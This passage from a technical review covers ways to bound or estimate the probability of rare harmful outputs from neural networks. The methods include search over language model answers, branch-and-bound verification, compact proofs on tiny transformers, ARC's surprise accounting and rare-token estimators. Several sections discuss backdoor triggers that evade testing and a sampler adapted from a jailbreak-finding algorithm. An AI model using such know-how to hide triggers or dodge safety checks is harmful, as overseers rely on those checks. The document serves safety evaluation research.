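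The possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds a token. If a search through the tree finds some harmful answers, the sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. This bound is certain whatever search method is used, as long as we accept the catastrophe detector's labels. Nazeri and colleagues also assume that an answer that has become harmful stays harmful as more tokens are added, so the search can stop at that point and count the probability of the whole branch.

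The white-box search averages the model's internal activations over 64 harmful sample answers and over 64 harmless ones, and uses the difference between the two averages as a "harmful" direction. It then extends the partial answers that are both fairly probable and well aligned with this direction. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful answers, but the bound is still valid.

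Nazeri and colleagues compared random sampling with their own search, giving each a budget of 1,000 tokens. When they asked Microsoft's Phi-4 for the ingredients of an explosive, sampling found no harmful answer, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of one had an upper end of 26.4%. The search proved that this probability was at least 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. For a similar question to the small model Llama 3.2 3B, the upper end was 5.2% and the proven lower bound was 4.3 × 10⁻⁷. These figures are for a temperature of 1, and the bounds depend heavily on this setting, which makes unlikely tokens more likely as it rises. In another example with a single prompt, they saw no harmful samples at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.

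The comparison somewhat understates what sampling can do, because the upper end of 26.4% is based on only 12 clean answers and any serious test would use far more. The detector in these two experiments was also crude. It counted an answer as harmful if it mentioned any of three listed chemicals, even in a general description.

The more important limitation is that a lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. For Phi-4, the results are compatible with one harmful answer in every four attempts or one in every 40 trillion. To get a guaranteed upper bound from the tree, the search would have to find harmless answers that account for nearly all of the probability, which is hard when the probability is spread over a vast number of answers.

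### Why exact counting is hard

A guaranteed upper bound on failure probability over a whole input distribution has to cover inputs that nobody has run. If a network has finitely many inputs and all are equally likely, its failure probability is the number of failing inputs divided by the total. Computing it exactly is therefore a counting problem, which *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves to be #P-complete. #P ("sharp P") is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, and the #P-complete problems are the hardest in it. The proof builds on Katz and colleagues' encoding of 3-SAT puzzles. Each solution of the puzzle corresponds to one failing input, so counting the failing inputs also counts the solutions.

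The failure probability is much easier to approximate if an absolute error is acceptable. With tens of thousands of random runs, we can estimate it to within one percentage point with high confidence, however large the network is. But for rare failures we need the right order of magnitude, which is hard to get in the worst case. An estimate that is always within a factor of two of the truth must be zero exactly when no input fails, so we could use it to decide whether a failing input exists. That is the NP-complete problem that Katz and colleagues studied.

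### Splitting the input space

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on how often a network fails, and narrows the gap between them for as long as time permits. Branch and bound is a technique that divides a problem into pieces and stops working on a piece once a bound settles it.

A tiny network illustrates this. Its input x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its output is x − max(0, 2x − 1), and an output of 0.4 or more counts as a failure. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Failures occur for x between 0.4 and 0.6, so the true failure probability is 20%.

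A verifier could bound this figure with interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. When x ranges from 0 to 1, so does max(0, 2x − 1), so interval arithmetic bounds their difference between −1 and 1. These bounds are correct but far too wide to be useful, because the calculation ignores that both terms depend on the same x.

The ranges are tighter on shorter pieces. For x between 0.75 and 0.875, the second term lies between 0.5 and 0.75, so the output is at most 0.375 and the whole piece is safe. For x between 0.4375 and 0.5, the second term is zero, so the output is at least 0.4375 and the whole piece fails. The total probability of the pieces that certainly fail is a lower bound on the failure probability, and one minus the total probability of the pieces that are certainly safe is an upper bound. The verifier then halves the undecided pieces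 and repeats the calculation.

| Length of the smallest pieces | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0% | 37.5% |
| 1/16 | 6.3% | 31.3% |
| 1/32 | 15.6% | 28.1% |

With several inputs, the pieces are boxes. Boetius and colleagues work on the most probable undecided boxes first and replace interval arithmetic with CROWN, a tighter method that encloses each non-linear operation between two linear functions. They need to calculate the probability of each box exactly, which many common input distributions allow. They prove that the bounds are valid at every stage. They also prove that the bounds converge to the true value if the rules for choosing and splitting boxes are suitable and inputs exactly on the boundary between safe and failing have probability zero. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, and the program does not yet account for rounding errors.

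Boetius and colleagues tested the method on the five-input collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues used in their experiments. They measured how often three of the networks violate a safety property when all inputs are equally likely. An older tool had already computed the exact rates.

| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | Bounds after 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
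| N4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| N4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

Sampling would be far more precise here, though it would not give the certainty that the hour of computation does. A million random inputs would estimate the 1.43% rate to within about 0.02 percentage points with 95% confidence, and a desktop computer can run such a small network a million times in seconds.

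This certainty would matter most for rare failures, because a proof that a box is safe covers every input in it, including those too improbable to turn up in testing. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor, a hidden change that makes the network misbehave only on a rare trigger input. Testing would almost certainly miss it, but no valid proof could show that the box containing the trigger is safe. The upper bound on the failure probability could still be tiny, so a user concerned about attackers should check which boxes remain undecided as well as their total probability.

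The number of inputs limits the method. Boetius and colleagues built a series of harder problems from US census data, in which a network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and the verifier checks whether its predictions treat men and women similarly enough. Each network had one layer of ten units. The method solved every problem with up to seven input variables in less than 30 minutes, but it did not finish within an hour for eight, which allow 2.4 billion combinations of values.

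With four input variables, the running time hardly changed as networks grew to 10,000 units in a single layer or to ten layers of ten units. Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks were no better at this simple task, so they may not have learned anything more complicated. Language models are much larger and have far more inputs. Splitting each of five inputs once produces 32 boxes. A prompt of a thousand tokens has at least a thousand inputs, so splitting each once would produce at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ boxes, or about 10³⁰¹.

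## Proving the accuracy of very small transformers

Branch and bound divides the inputs into boxes without considering what the network has learned to do. A proof can be much shorter if it groups inputs that the network handles in the same way, but someone must first work out how the network handles them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to do this by reverse-engineering the network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned such an analysis into formal proofs about tiny transformers. They chose the simplest task they could because they wanted to know whether anyone can reason formally about a model with less computation than running it on every input.

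### Finding the largest of four numbers

The model receives four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and Gross and colleagues treat them all as equally likely. They trained 151 models from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the inputs. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of all inputs.

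Each model has a single attention layer. Attention gives each of the four input numbers a score s, converts the scores into weights that are proportional to eˢ and add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the numbers' contributions to the output. The model then adds a further term, the direct path, which depends only on the last number. The result is a score for each of the 64 possible answers, and the model outputs the one with the highest score.

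The model learned a simple algorithm that attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in size, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4. Each number mostly raises its own output score. If the input is 5, 20, 12, 21, for example, 21 gets about 77% of the weight and 20 gets nearly all the rest. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only about 0.01% of inputs contain nothing larger. The order of the numbers and the direct path make little difference.

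### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

Each proof consists of a general theorem and a calculation on a particular model's weights. The theorem guarantees that the calculation gives a lower bound on accuracy for any model of this design. The calculation makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion.

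A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose we fix the largest number, the last number and one wrong answer, and ignore the order of the numbers for now. The model scores the right answer above the wrong one exactly when a certain sum, with one term for each number in the input, is negative. If the two remaining numbers are x and y, the sum is c + g(x) + g(y). This is the average of c + 2g(x) and c + 2g(y), so it is negative if both of these are. That means if the model is right when x appears twice and when y appears twice, it is also right when x and y appear together. We therefore only need to check inputs with at most three different numbers, of which there are only about 64³ combinations. The proof accounts for order by assuming the worst arrangement.

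This "cubic" proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and establishes an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. This bound is lower than the models' true accuracy because the proof does not certify any input containing a number that fails the check, even if the model gets that input right. It leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs uncertified, although the models get only about 13,000 wrong.

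Gross and colleagues also devised 100 still shorter strategies, for a total of 102, that avoid going through all combinations of three numbers. Because attention depends almost entirely on the size of the numbers, a proof can group all those well below the largest and assume that each contributes as harmfully as the worst of them. Such a proof cannot cover inputs in which the second-largest number is too close to the largest, which made up about 6.9% of inputs for the model they examined most closely.

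The shorter proofs also bound parts of the network separately, which makes the total bound loose, as in interval arithmetic. Suppose one part contributes y and another −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −10. The fix is to compute the second part's average for each value of y and move it into the first part before taking the minimums, which makes the bound exact in this example. In the real proofs, it raises the accuracy bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

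| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% (exact) |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| The same, with the cheapest treatment of attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The treatment that uses the least compute saves hardly any operations at this size, but it makes the compute for those two parts grow more slowly as the vocabulary gets larger.

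The cubic proof also works well for longer inputs. Gross and colleagues applied their strategies to 604 more models, some of which find the largest of 20 numbers. For the 20-number models, the cubic proof took less than two minutes and gave an average lower bound of 88.4% on accuracy. Brute force would need about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as were used to train GPT-3.

Like branch and bound, the cubic proof gives a guaranteed but loose upper bound on the failure probability. For four input numbers, the bound is 4.7%, about 60 times the true rate. For 20, the 11.6% of inputs left uncertified number about 10³⁵, and any of them could be a backdoor trigger. The proofs also treat the model's arithmetic as exact, and Gross and colleagues leave rounding errors to future work.

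### Proofs as a test of explanations

A proof gives a tighter bound if the explanation behind it is more faithful to the model. Several of the shorter proof strategies assume that an attention score depends only on the number being scored, and their bounds tend to be tighter for those of the 151 models where this assumption is closer to the truth. Across different types of proof, the relationship reverses, because the proofs that rely most on an explanation also simplify the model most.

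*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations of networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used them to compare explanations of networks that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the group of reorderings of five objects. Earlier researchers had attributed two different algorithms to the same kind of network. A new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than either earlier one.

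The transformers that find the largest number have no ReLU layer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) analyses a ReLU layer in a network that adds numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. The layer's output is a sum over many neurons, which closely approximates an integral with a known formula. An analyst can bound the difference between the sum and the integral without running the network on each input. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that, on the same task, certain idealised networks almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons goes to infinity. This does not establish the accuracy of any trained network.

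### Small errors at their worst

The shortest proofs give weak bounds mainly because of how small errors combine. The attention scores for all pairs of numbers form a 64 × 64 table, which is the product of four matrices. To avoid multiplying the matrices in full, Gross and colleagues split each one into a simple main part and a small remainder. They calculate the effect of the main parts exactly and look for a bound on the product of the remainders, which resemble random noise.

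When we multiply noisy matrices, each entry of the result is a sum of many positive and negative terms that mostly cancel. If we add 32 terms, each randomly +1 or −1, the total is typically about 6 in size but could be as large as 32. Multiplying four matrices of this width involves three nested sums of this kind, so the worst case can be roughly 180 times the typical one. A proof must allow for the worst case unless it can show that the signs don't line up.

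In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the remainders change the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85, which is harmless because the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7 on the same scale. The best bound they could prove without multiplying out all four matrices was 5.67. A faster method, whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of weights, gave a bound of 97. An error that large could confuse numbers 13 apart. A bound based only on the overall size of each matrix was 2,732, about six times the difference between the scores of 0 and 63.

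These errors come from one product in a one-layer model, and each further layer can multiply them again. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why random errors don't build up across layers. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of the typical case.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the project, went further in June 2024. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, it called provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, because a proof has to rule out every harmful interaction and the absence of structure is hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although 1/10 is clearly the best guess. ARC proposes to assume that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out (the presumption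 of independence) and to revise the estimate when someone finds more. Its researchers estimated the accuracy of the same small transformers this way. Their estimate roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them, and ARC reports that it is much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four remainders with random values from the same distribution, and the largest effect on a score difference averaged 1.31. That is closer to the true 1.85 than any of their bounds that take little compute. But 1.85 is about four standard deviations above 1.31, so the remainders were not purely random. The errors are larger for larger numbers, perhaps because a large maximum usually has a wider lead over the runner-up, which leaves room for more error in training. An estimate that treated the remainders as random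 would be about 30% too low. This does no harm here, but unlike a valid bound, a best guess can understate the error.

### Surprise accounting

If an explanation no longer has to be a proof, we need another way to judge how good it is. ARC measures this in bits of surprise. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits, so one coin landing heads has one bit and ten in a row have ten. The score of an explanation, where lower is better, has two parts:

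Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first part counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we accept them. The two parts correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but we can add them because they have the same unit.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The top half combines them into one value through seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates at some points. The bottom half has the same layout and inputs, and a final OR gate joins the two halves. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

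Without an explanation, each of these 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin toss, so the total surprise is 256 bits. We can first specify that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND, which takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three-quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise drops to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. In the first layer, each position in one half has a NOT gate exactly when the matching position in the other half does not, so the two halves start from opposite values. In all later layers, the NOT gates in the two halves match. If the AND and OR gates are random, the negative correlation between the halves shrinks by half at each layer, from −1 to −1/8 at the final gate. This lowers the chance that both halves are false from 1/4 to 7/32. The circuit should then output "true" about 78% of the time, which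 leaves 91 bits. But describing the pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair of positions it covers, so the total hardly changes.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. "Not (A and B)" is equivalent to "not A or not B", so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of them must therefore be true, so the result is no longer surprising.

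| What the explanation includes | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The last explanation amounts to a proof, but the others receive credit without being proofs. An analyst can also use the scoring to decide when to stop looking. ARC's researcher built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and deriving the bottom half from it, so barring a coincidence there is nothing more to find. For a trained network, ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If a network has only memorised a list of facts, the list may be the best available explanation.

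It is hard to decide what would qualify as a coincidence. In the circuit, it is natural to count one bit for each choice between AND and OR, but a trained network has no equally obvious baseline, and different baselines could lead to different scores.

### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, built to test the limits of such explanations. ARC has worked longest on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and update a set of neurons after each. These networks must find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence drawn from a Gaussian distribution. To explain one, ARC requires a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, deduced from the network's structure rather than from sample runs. The explanation is complete if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model.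 As a more practical test, ARC also compares the estimate's error with that of random sampling using the same amount of compute.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has ten parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. The difference between its two output scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. In the other two, the answer would always be right if the coefficients were equal, and they differ by only about one part in 2¹¹. The network is therefore wrong only in two slivers between its dividing line and the correct one. Together these cover an angle of about 1/2¹¹ radians out of 2π, which gives an error rate of about one in 13,000.

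This estimate is very close to the measured rate and took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The researchers count 14 bits of surprise for the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 for the comparisons in the first four regions and 22 for the two near-equalities. The 40-bit total plausibly matches the optimisation involved, so ARC considers the network fully understood. The method does on a tiny scale what a safety analysis would need to do, which is to find the rate of a rare failure from the weights alone. But it does not carry over to deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps.

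The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and their estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling. They believe they more or less understand this network, but they are less sure than they were about the previous one.

The researchers have not managed to explain a network with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers with 16 neurons and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out approximately what five of the neurons compute. Some track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one position left out, which is useful because leaving out the largest number reveals the second-largest. Using this idea, they designed a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. However, most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections,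 and the researchers could not match most of the network's neurons to those in their design. They also have no good way to handle the errors in their approximations, which matter more as the neurons become more complicated.

ARC has therefore set an open challenge to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. It would regard success on this network, or on most of the larger ones in the collection, as a major research breakthrough. Large language models can easily do the same tasks, so ARC considers explaining these small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large language models.

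## Estimating the chance of a rare token

The AlgZoo networks fail often enough that ARC can check its estimates of their accuracy by sampling. Many dangerous failures would be too rare to measure this way. Wu (2025) calls the task of estimating the probabilities of such failures low-probability estimation in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*. Wu and Hilton (2024) compared several methods for this task on small transformers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, and presented the results at ICLR in 2025.

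### The benchmark

A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and usually picks the next token at random, favouring those with high logits. Wu and Hilton removed this randomness by always taking the token with the highest logit, so only the input is random. They asked how often a particular target token has the highest logit.

The experiments used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The inputs come from eight distributions of random text. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another produces random pieces of Python code ending with a colon, and a third produces "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. In every distribution, the token at each position is independent of the others, so the English inputs are strings of unrelated words.

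To measure the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran the models on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. For each distribution, they then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with a measured probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in a sample of this size, so the measured probabilities of the rarest tokens have a standard error of almost 50%.

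Each estimation method had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. With naive sampling, which counts how often the target token appears, this budget gives a 48% chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 token at least once. The chance is 6% for a one-in-a-million token and 0.007% for a one-in-a-billion token, so nearly all the estimates would be zero.

### Searching for inputs that produce the token

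Importance sampling makes the rare event more common and then reweights the results. Suppose the input is a string of random digits, and the model outputs the target token only if the last six digits are all 7s. The probability is one in a million. Instead, we sample strings in which each of the last six digits has a 50% chance of being a 7. One string in 64 now produces the token. Each of these strings is 5⁶ = 15,625 times as likely as before, so we count it as 1/15,625 of a success. A thousand samples produce the token about 16 times, which gives an estimate of 16/1,000 × 1/15,625, or about one in a million.

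Let p(x) be the original probability of an input x and q(x) its probability under the new distribution. The estimate is the average of p(x)/q(x) over samples from q, with inputs that don't produce the token counted as zero. It is correct on average if q gives every input that produces the token some chance of appearing. But a poor choice of q may require as many samples as the original distribution, or more.

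Wu and Hilton's first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), adjusts each position in the input separately. It uses the gradient of the target logit to estimate how much the logit would change if a different token stood at a given position. Averaging this effect over many inputs gives a score s for every token at every position. ITGIS multiplies each token's original probability by e^(s/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The constant T determines how far the new distribution is from the original. In the digit example, 7s would get high scores in the last six positions.

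ITGIS works badly if the effect of a token depends on its neighbours. Suppose the target logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same. If all tokens are equally common, no single token raises the logit on average, so ITGIS leaves their probabilities unchanged.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) instead scores whole inputs, making the probability of each input x proportional to p(x) · e^(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target logit. There are far too many inputs to calculate these probabilities and sample directly, so MHIS takes a random walk. At each step, it picks a position and uses the gradient to propose a promising replacement token. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit each input, in the long run, in proportion to its desired probability. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for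 finding jailbreak prompts.

A search can also find one way of producing the token and miss another. If six 3s in a row also triggered the token in the digit example, its true probability would be two in a million. But the distribution that favours 7s lowers the chance of six 3s from one in a million to one in 34 million. A thousand runs would almost certainly give an estimate of about one in a million, half the true value, and the results would show no sign of the error. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) warns that importance sampling can do worse than naive sampling when a rare event has more than one likely route.

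### Recombining activations

Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) estimates the probability without finding any input that produces the token. It uses the model's final activation, a list of 512 numbers from which a single matrix multiplication computes all the logits. The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the final activations.
2. "Whiten" the activations, which means changing the coordinates so that each has the same variance and no two are correlated.
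3. Find the shortest whitened vector for which the target token has the highest logit. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the likeliest activation that produces the token.
4. Split each recorded activation into a part a along the direction of this vector and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, and calculate the fraction of combinations in which the target token comes out on top.

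With 65,536 recorded activations, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, the same as the number of inputs sampled for the true answers. QLD can count the combinations in which the target token wins without checking each one. For a given b, each rival token sets an upper or lower limit on a, and together these limits define the interval in which the target token wins. Once the values of a are sorted, the algorithm can quickly count how many fall in that interval.

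For example, suppose the target token wins only if a and b both take unusual values, each of which occurs once in 10,000 inputs. The sample should contain six or seven cases of each, but probably no input with both. QLD applies the presumption of independence to these two parts of the activation and estimates the probability of the combination as one in 100 million. The estimate is wrong if a connection between a and b makes the combination more or less likely.

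Wu and Hilton also tested a simpler baseline that fits a Gaussian distribution to the gap between the target logit and the highest logit. They call both methods activation extrapolation, because both fit a distribution to ordinary activations and use it to estimate the probability of an event not seen in the data. They describe this approach as non-constructive because it gives a probability without finding an example of the event.

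QLD is only partly mechanistic. It uses the model's weights for the last step, from activation to logits, but relies on sampled activations for everything before that. A backdoor's rare trigger might switch on a feature that stayed off in all 65,536 runs. Recombining the recorded activations can never produce that feature, so QLD would miss the backdoor, just as naive sampling would.

### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

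Squared error is useless here, because an estimate of zero is never off by more than 0.00001. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, which depends only on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate. The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low.

The Itakura–Saito loss is also a proper scoring rule, so an uncertain forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a token's probability is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in a billion. The overall chance of seeing the token on the next run is then about one in 200,000, and reporting this minimises the expected loss. The squared error of the logarithm, a common alternative, is minimised in expectation by reporting one in ten million, which is 50 times lower.

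The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and the methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and setting to minimise the loss, using the true probabilities of the other tokens.

After this calibration, both importance-sampling methods did better than QLD. QLD beat the Gaussian baseline, which was barely better than giving the same well-chosen estimate for every token. ITGIS was the best method on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* attributes this change to larger models being less like linear functions and depending more on interactions between tokens.

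### When searching for inputs must fail

Despite this ranking, ARC describes a model on which searching would fail. The model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string that looks random. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input with a given hash, so importance sampling would return zero for practically any chosen output. Treating the hash as random gives an easy estimate of the probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

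Even here, the estimate is a best guess about a typical output. If the inputs are also random 256-bit strings and the hash behaves like a random function, about 37% of possible outputs have no input that produces them. The true probability of those outputs is zero, but no known method can identify them.

The benchmark contains no such extreme case. Wu and Hilton selected only tokens that had appeared in their large sample, so at least one input in a billion or so produces each target. The models are also small enough for gradients to be a useful guide, so the results do not show which approach would work better on a model whose failures are hard to find.

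### The same methods without calibration

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the calibration requires the probabilities that the methods are supposed to estimate. Any comparison needs the true probabilities for scoring, but the calibration also uses them to adjust the estimates. The constant b replaces an estimate of zero with a reasonable guess. If a method's estimates are always a thousand times too high, the constant a can remove the error. A good calibrated score therefore shows that the estimates contain information about the true probabilities, but a user who doesn't know those probabilities could not assume that the uncalibrated estimates are accurate.

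Parulekar and Liu reran the methods on the same benchmark and compared the raw estimates with the true probabilities. ITGIS and MHIS frequently returned zero for the rarest tokens because their searches found no input that produced them. QLD avoided zeros, but its estimates were systematically too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu also found and fixed a bug in the public QLD code, which treated some allowed activations near a boundary as violations. The fix improves QLD's results, so Wu and Hilton's original ranking understated how well QLD works.

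Parulekar and Liu attribute QLD's bias to the fact that uncorrelated variables need not be independent. Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated. It would also make them independent if activations were Gaussian, but real activations have outliers that a Gaussian distribution would practically never produce. For example, suppose (a, b) takes the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) with equal probability. Then a and b are uncorrelated, and each equals 1 a quarter of the time. QLD would estimate a 1/16 chance that both equal 1, although this never happens.

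Dependence can also make the estimate too low, for instance if the same inputs tend to make both parts large. Dependence therefore explains why QLD makes errors, but not why most of them are overestimates. Parulekar and Liu observed that pattern in the data but did not derive it.

### Reaching a rare event in steps

Parulekar and Liu's own method is based on multilevel splitting, which researchers introduced in the 1950s to study particle transmission and the shapes of polymer molecules. Multilevel splitting treats a very rare event as the last in a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can become nine successive one-in-ten steps.

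Let s be the target logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The target token has the highest logit when s reaches zero. We draw 1,000 samples and set the first level so that 100 of them reach it. We discard the other 900 and copy the remaining 100 until there are 1,000 again. We then move each copy randomly many times, rejecting any move that would take it below the level. This turns the copies into fresh samples from the part of the distribution above the first level. About one in ten of them will reach a second, higher level, and we repeat the process. If the ninth level is at s = 0, the estimate is (1/10)⁹, or one in a billion.

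Written out for levels L₁ to L_K, with L₀ = −∞, the calculation is:

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁ | s ≥ L₀) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_K₋₁)

*Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) describes an unbiased estimator of this product for levels fixed in advance. The adaptive version sets each level based on the current samples. In practice, the result also depends on how far the copies move. If they stay close to the survivors they came from, the method may explore only a small part of the region it is supposed to measure.

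*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied multilevel splitting to the inputs of computer vision networks. The small random changes this method uses are easy to make to an image, but replacing even one token in a text is a much bigger change. ARC also points out that splitting over inputs still has to find inputs that produce the event. It would fail on the hash example because an input whose hash is nearly right is no closer than any other input to one whose hash is exactly right.

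Parulekar and Liu avoid both problems by moving through activations instead of inputs. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), works with a set of 2,000 activations and keeps about 40% of them at each level, so a one-in-a-billion token takes about 23 levels. Between levels, the method attempts 900 moves for each activation. Each move combines random noise with a small push towards more typical activations, and the method rejects it if the score falls below the current level.

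GA-AMLS needs a probability distribution over activations to determine which ones are typical. Parulekar and Liu use 65,536 sampled activations to whiten the coordinates, then assume that each coordinate independently follows a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. They acknowledge that this method also assumes independence. It may also count activations that no actual text would produce.

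The estimates depend heavily on the shape of the distribution's tails. Parulekar and Liu tested four versions of the distribution on 12 tokens for hexadecimal inputs, the hardest case, and counted how many estimates were at least a thousand times too low.

| Assumed distribution of each coordinate | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, heaviest tails tested | 0 of 12 |
| Student-t, the version used in the main experiments | 1 of 12 |
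| Student-t, lighter tails | 6 of 12 |
| Gaussian | 11 of 12 |

For Python code ending with a colon and for English words, the choice made much less difference. But a user who cannot check the answers would not know whether a model resembles the easy cases or the difficult one. Ordinary samples provide little information about extreme activations, so the estimate depends on a guess about the distribution where there is little data. Parulekar and Liu sensibly chose the distribution by testing it on tokens common enough to measure by sampling, with probabilities between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. This helps only if the distribution works equally well for much rarer tokens.

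### How the penalty changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates with a new family of proper scoring rules, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is the integral of |t − q| / (t + ε)^α over t between q and p, multiplied by q^(α−2). The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The factor q^(α−2) makes a tenfold error count about equally for common and rare tokens.

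The exponent α determines how heavily the formula penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate that is ten times too low has the same penalty as one that is ten times too high. At α = 2, the formula matches the Itakura–Saito loss except for ε. If we ignore ε, the penalties are as follows.

| Error in the estimate | Penalty at α = 1.5 | Penalty at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
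| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59.3 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59.3 | 992.1 |

With the roughly symmetric penalty, GA-AMLS had the lowest average over the eight input distributions on the one-layer and four-layer models and practically tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more than overestimates, QLD had a lower average than GA-AMLS on all three models.

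| Penalty | Layers | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
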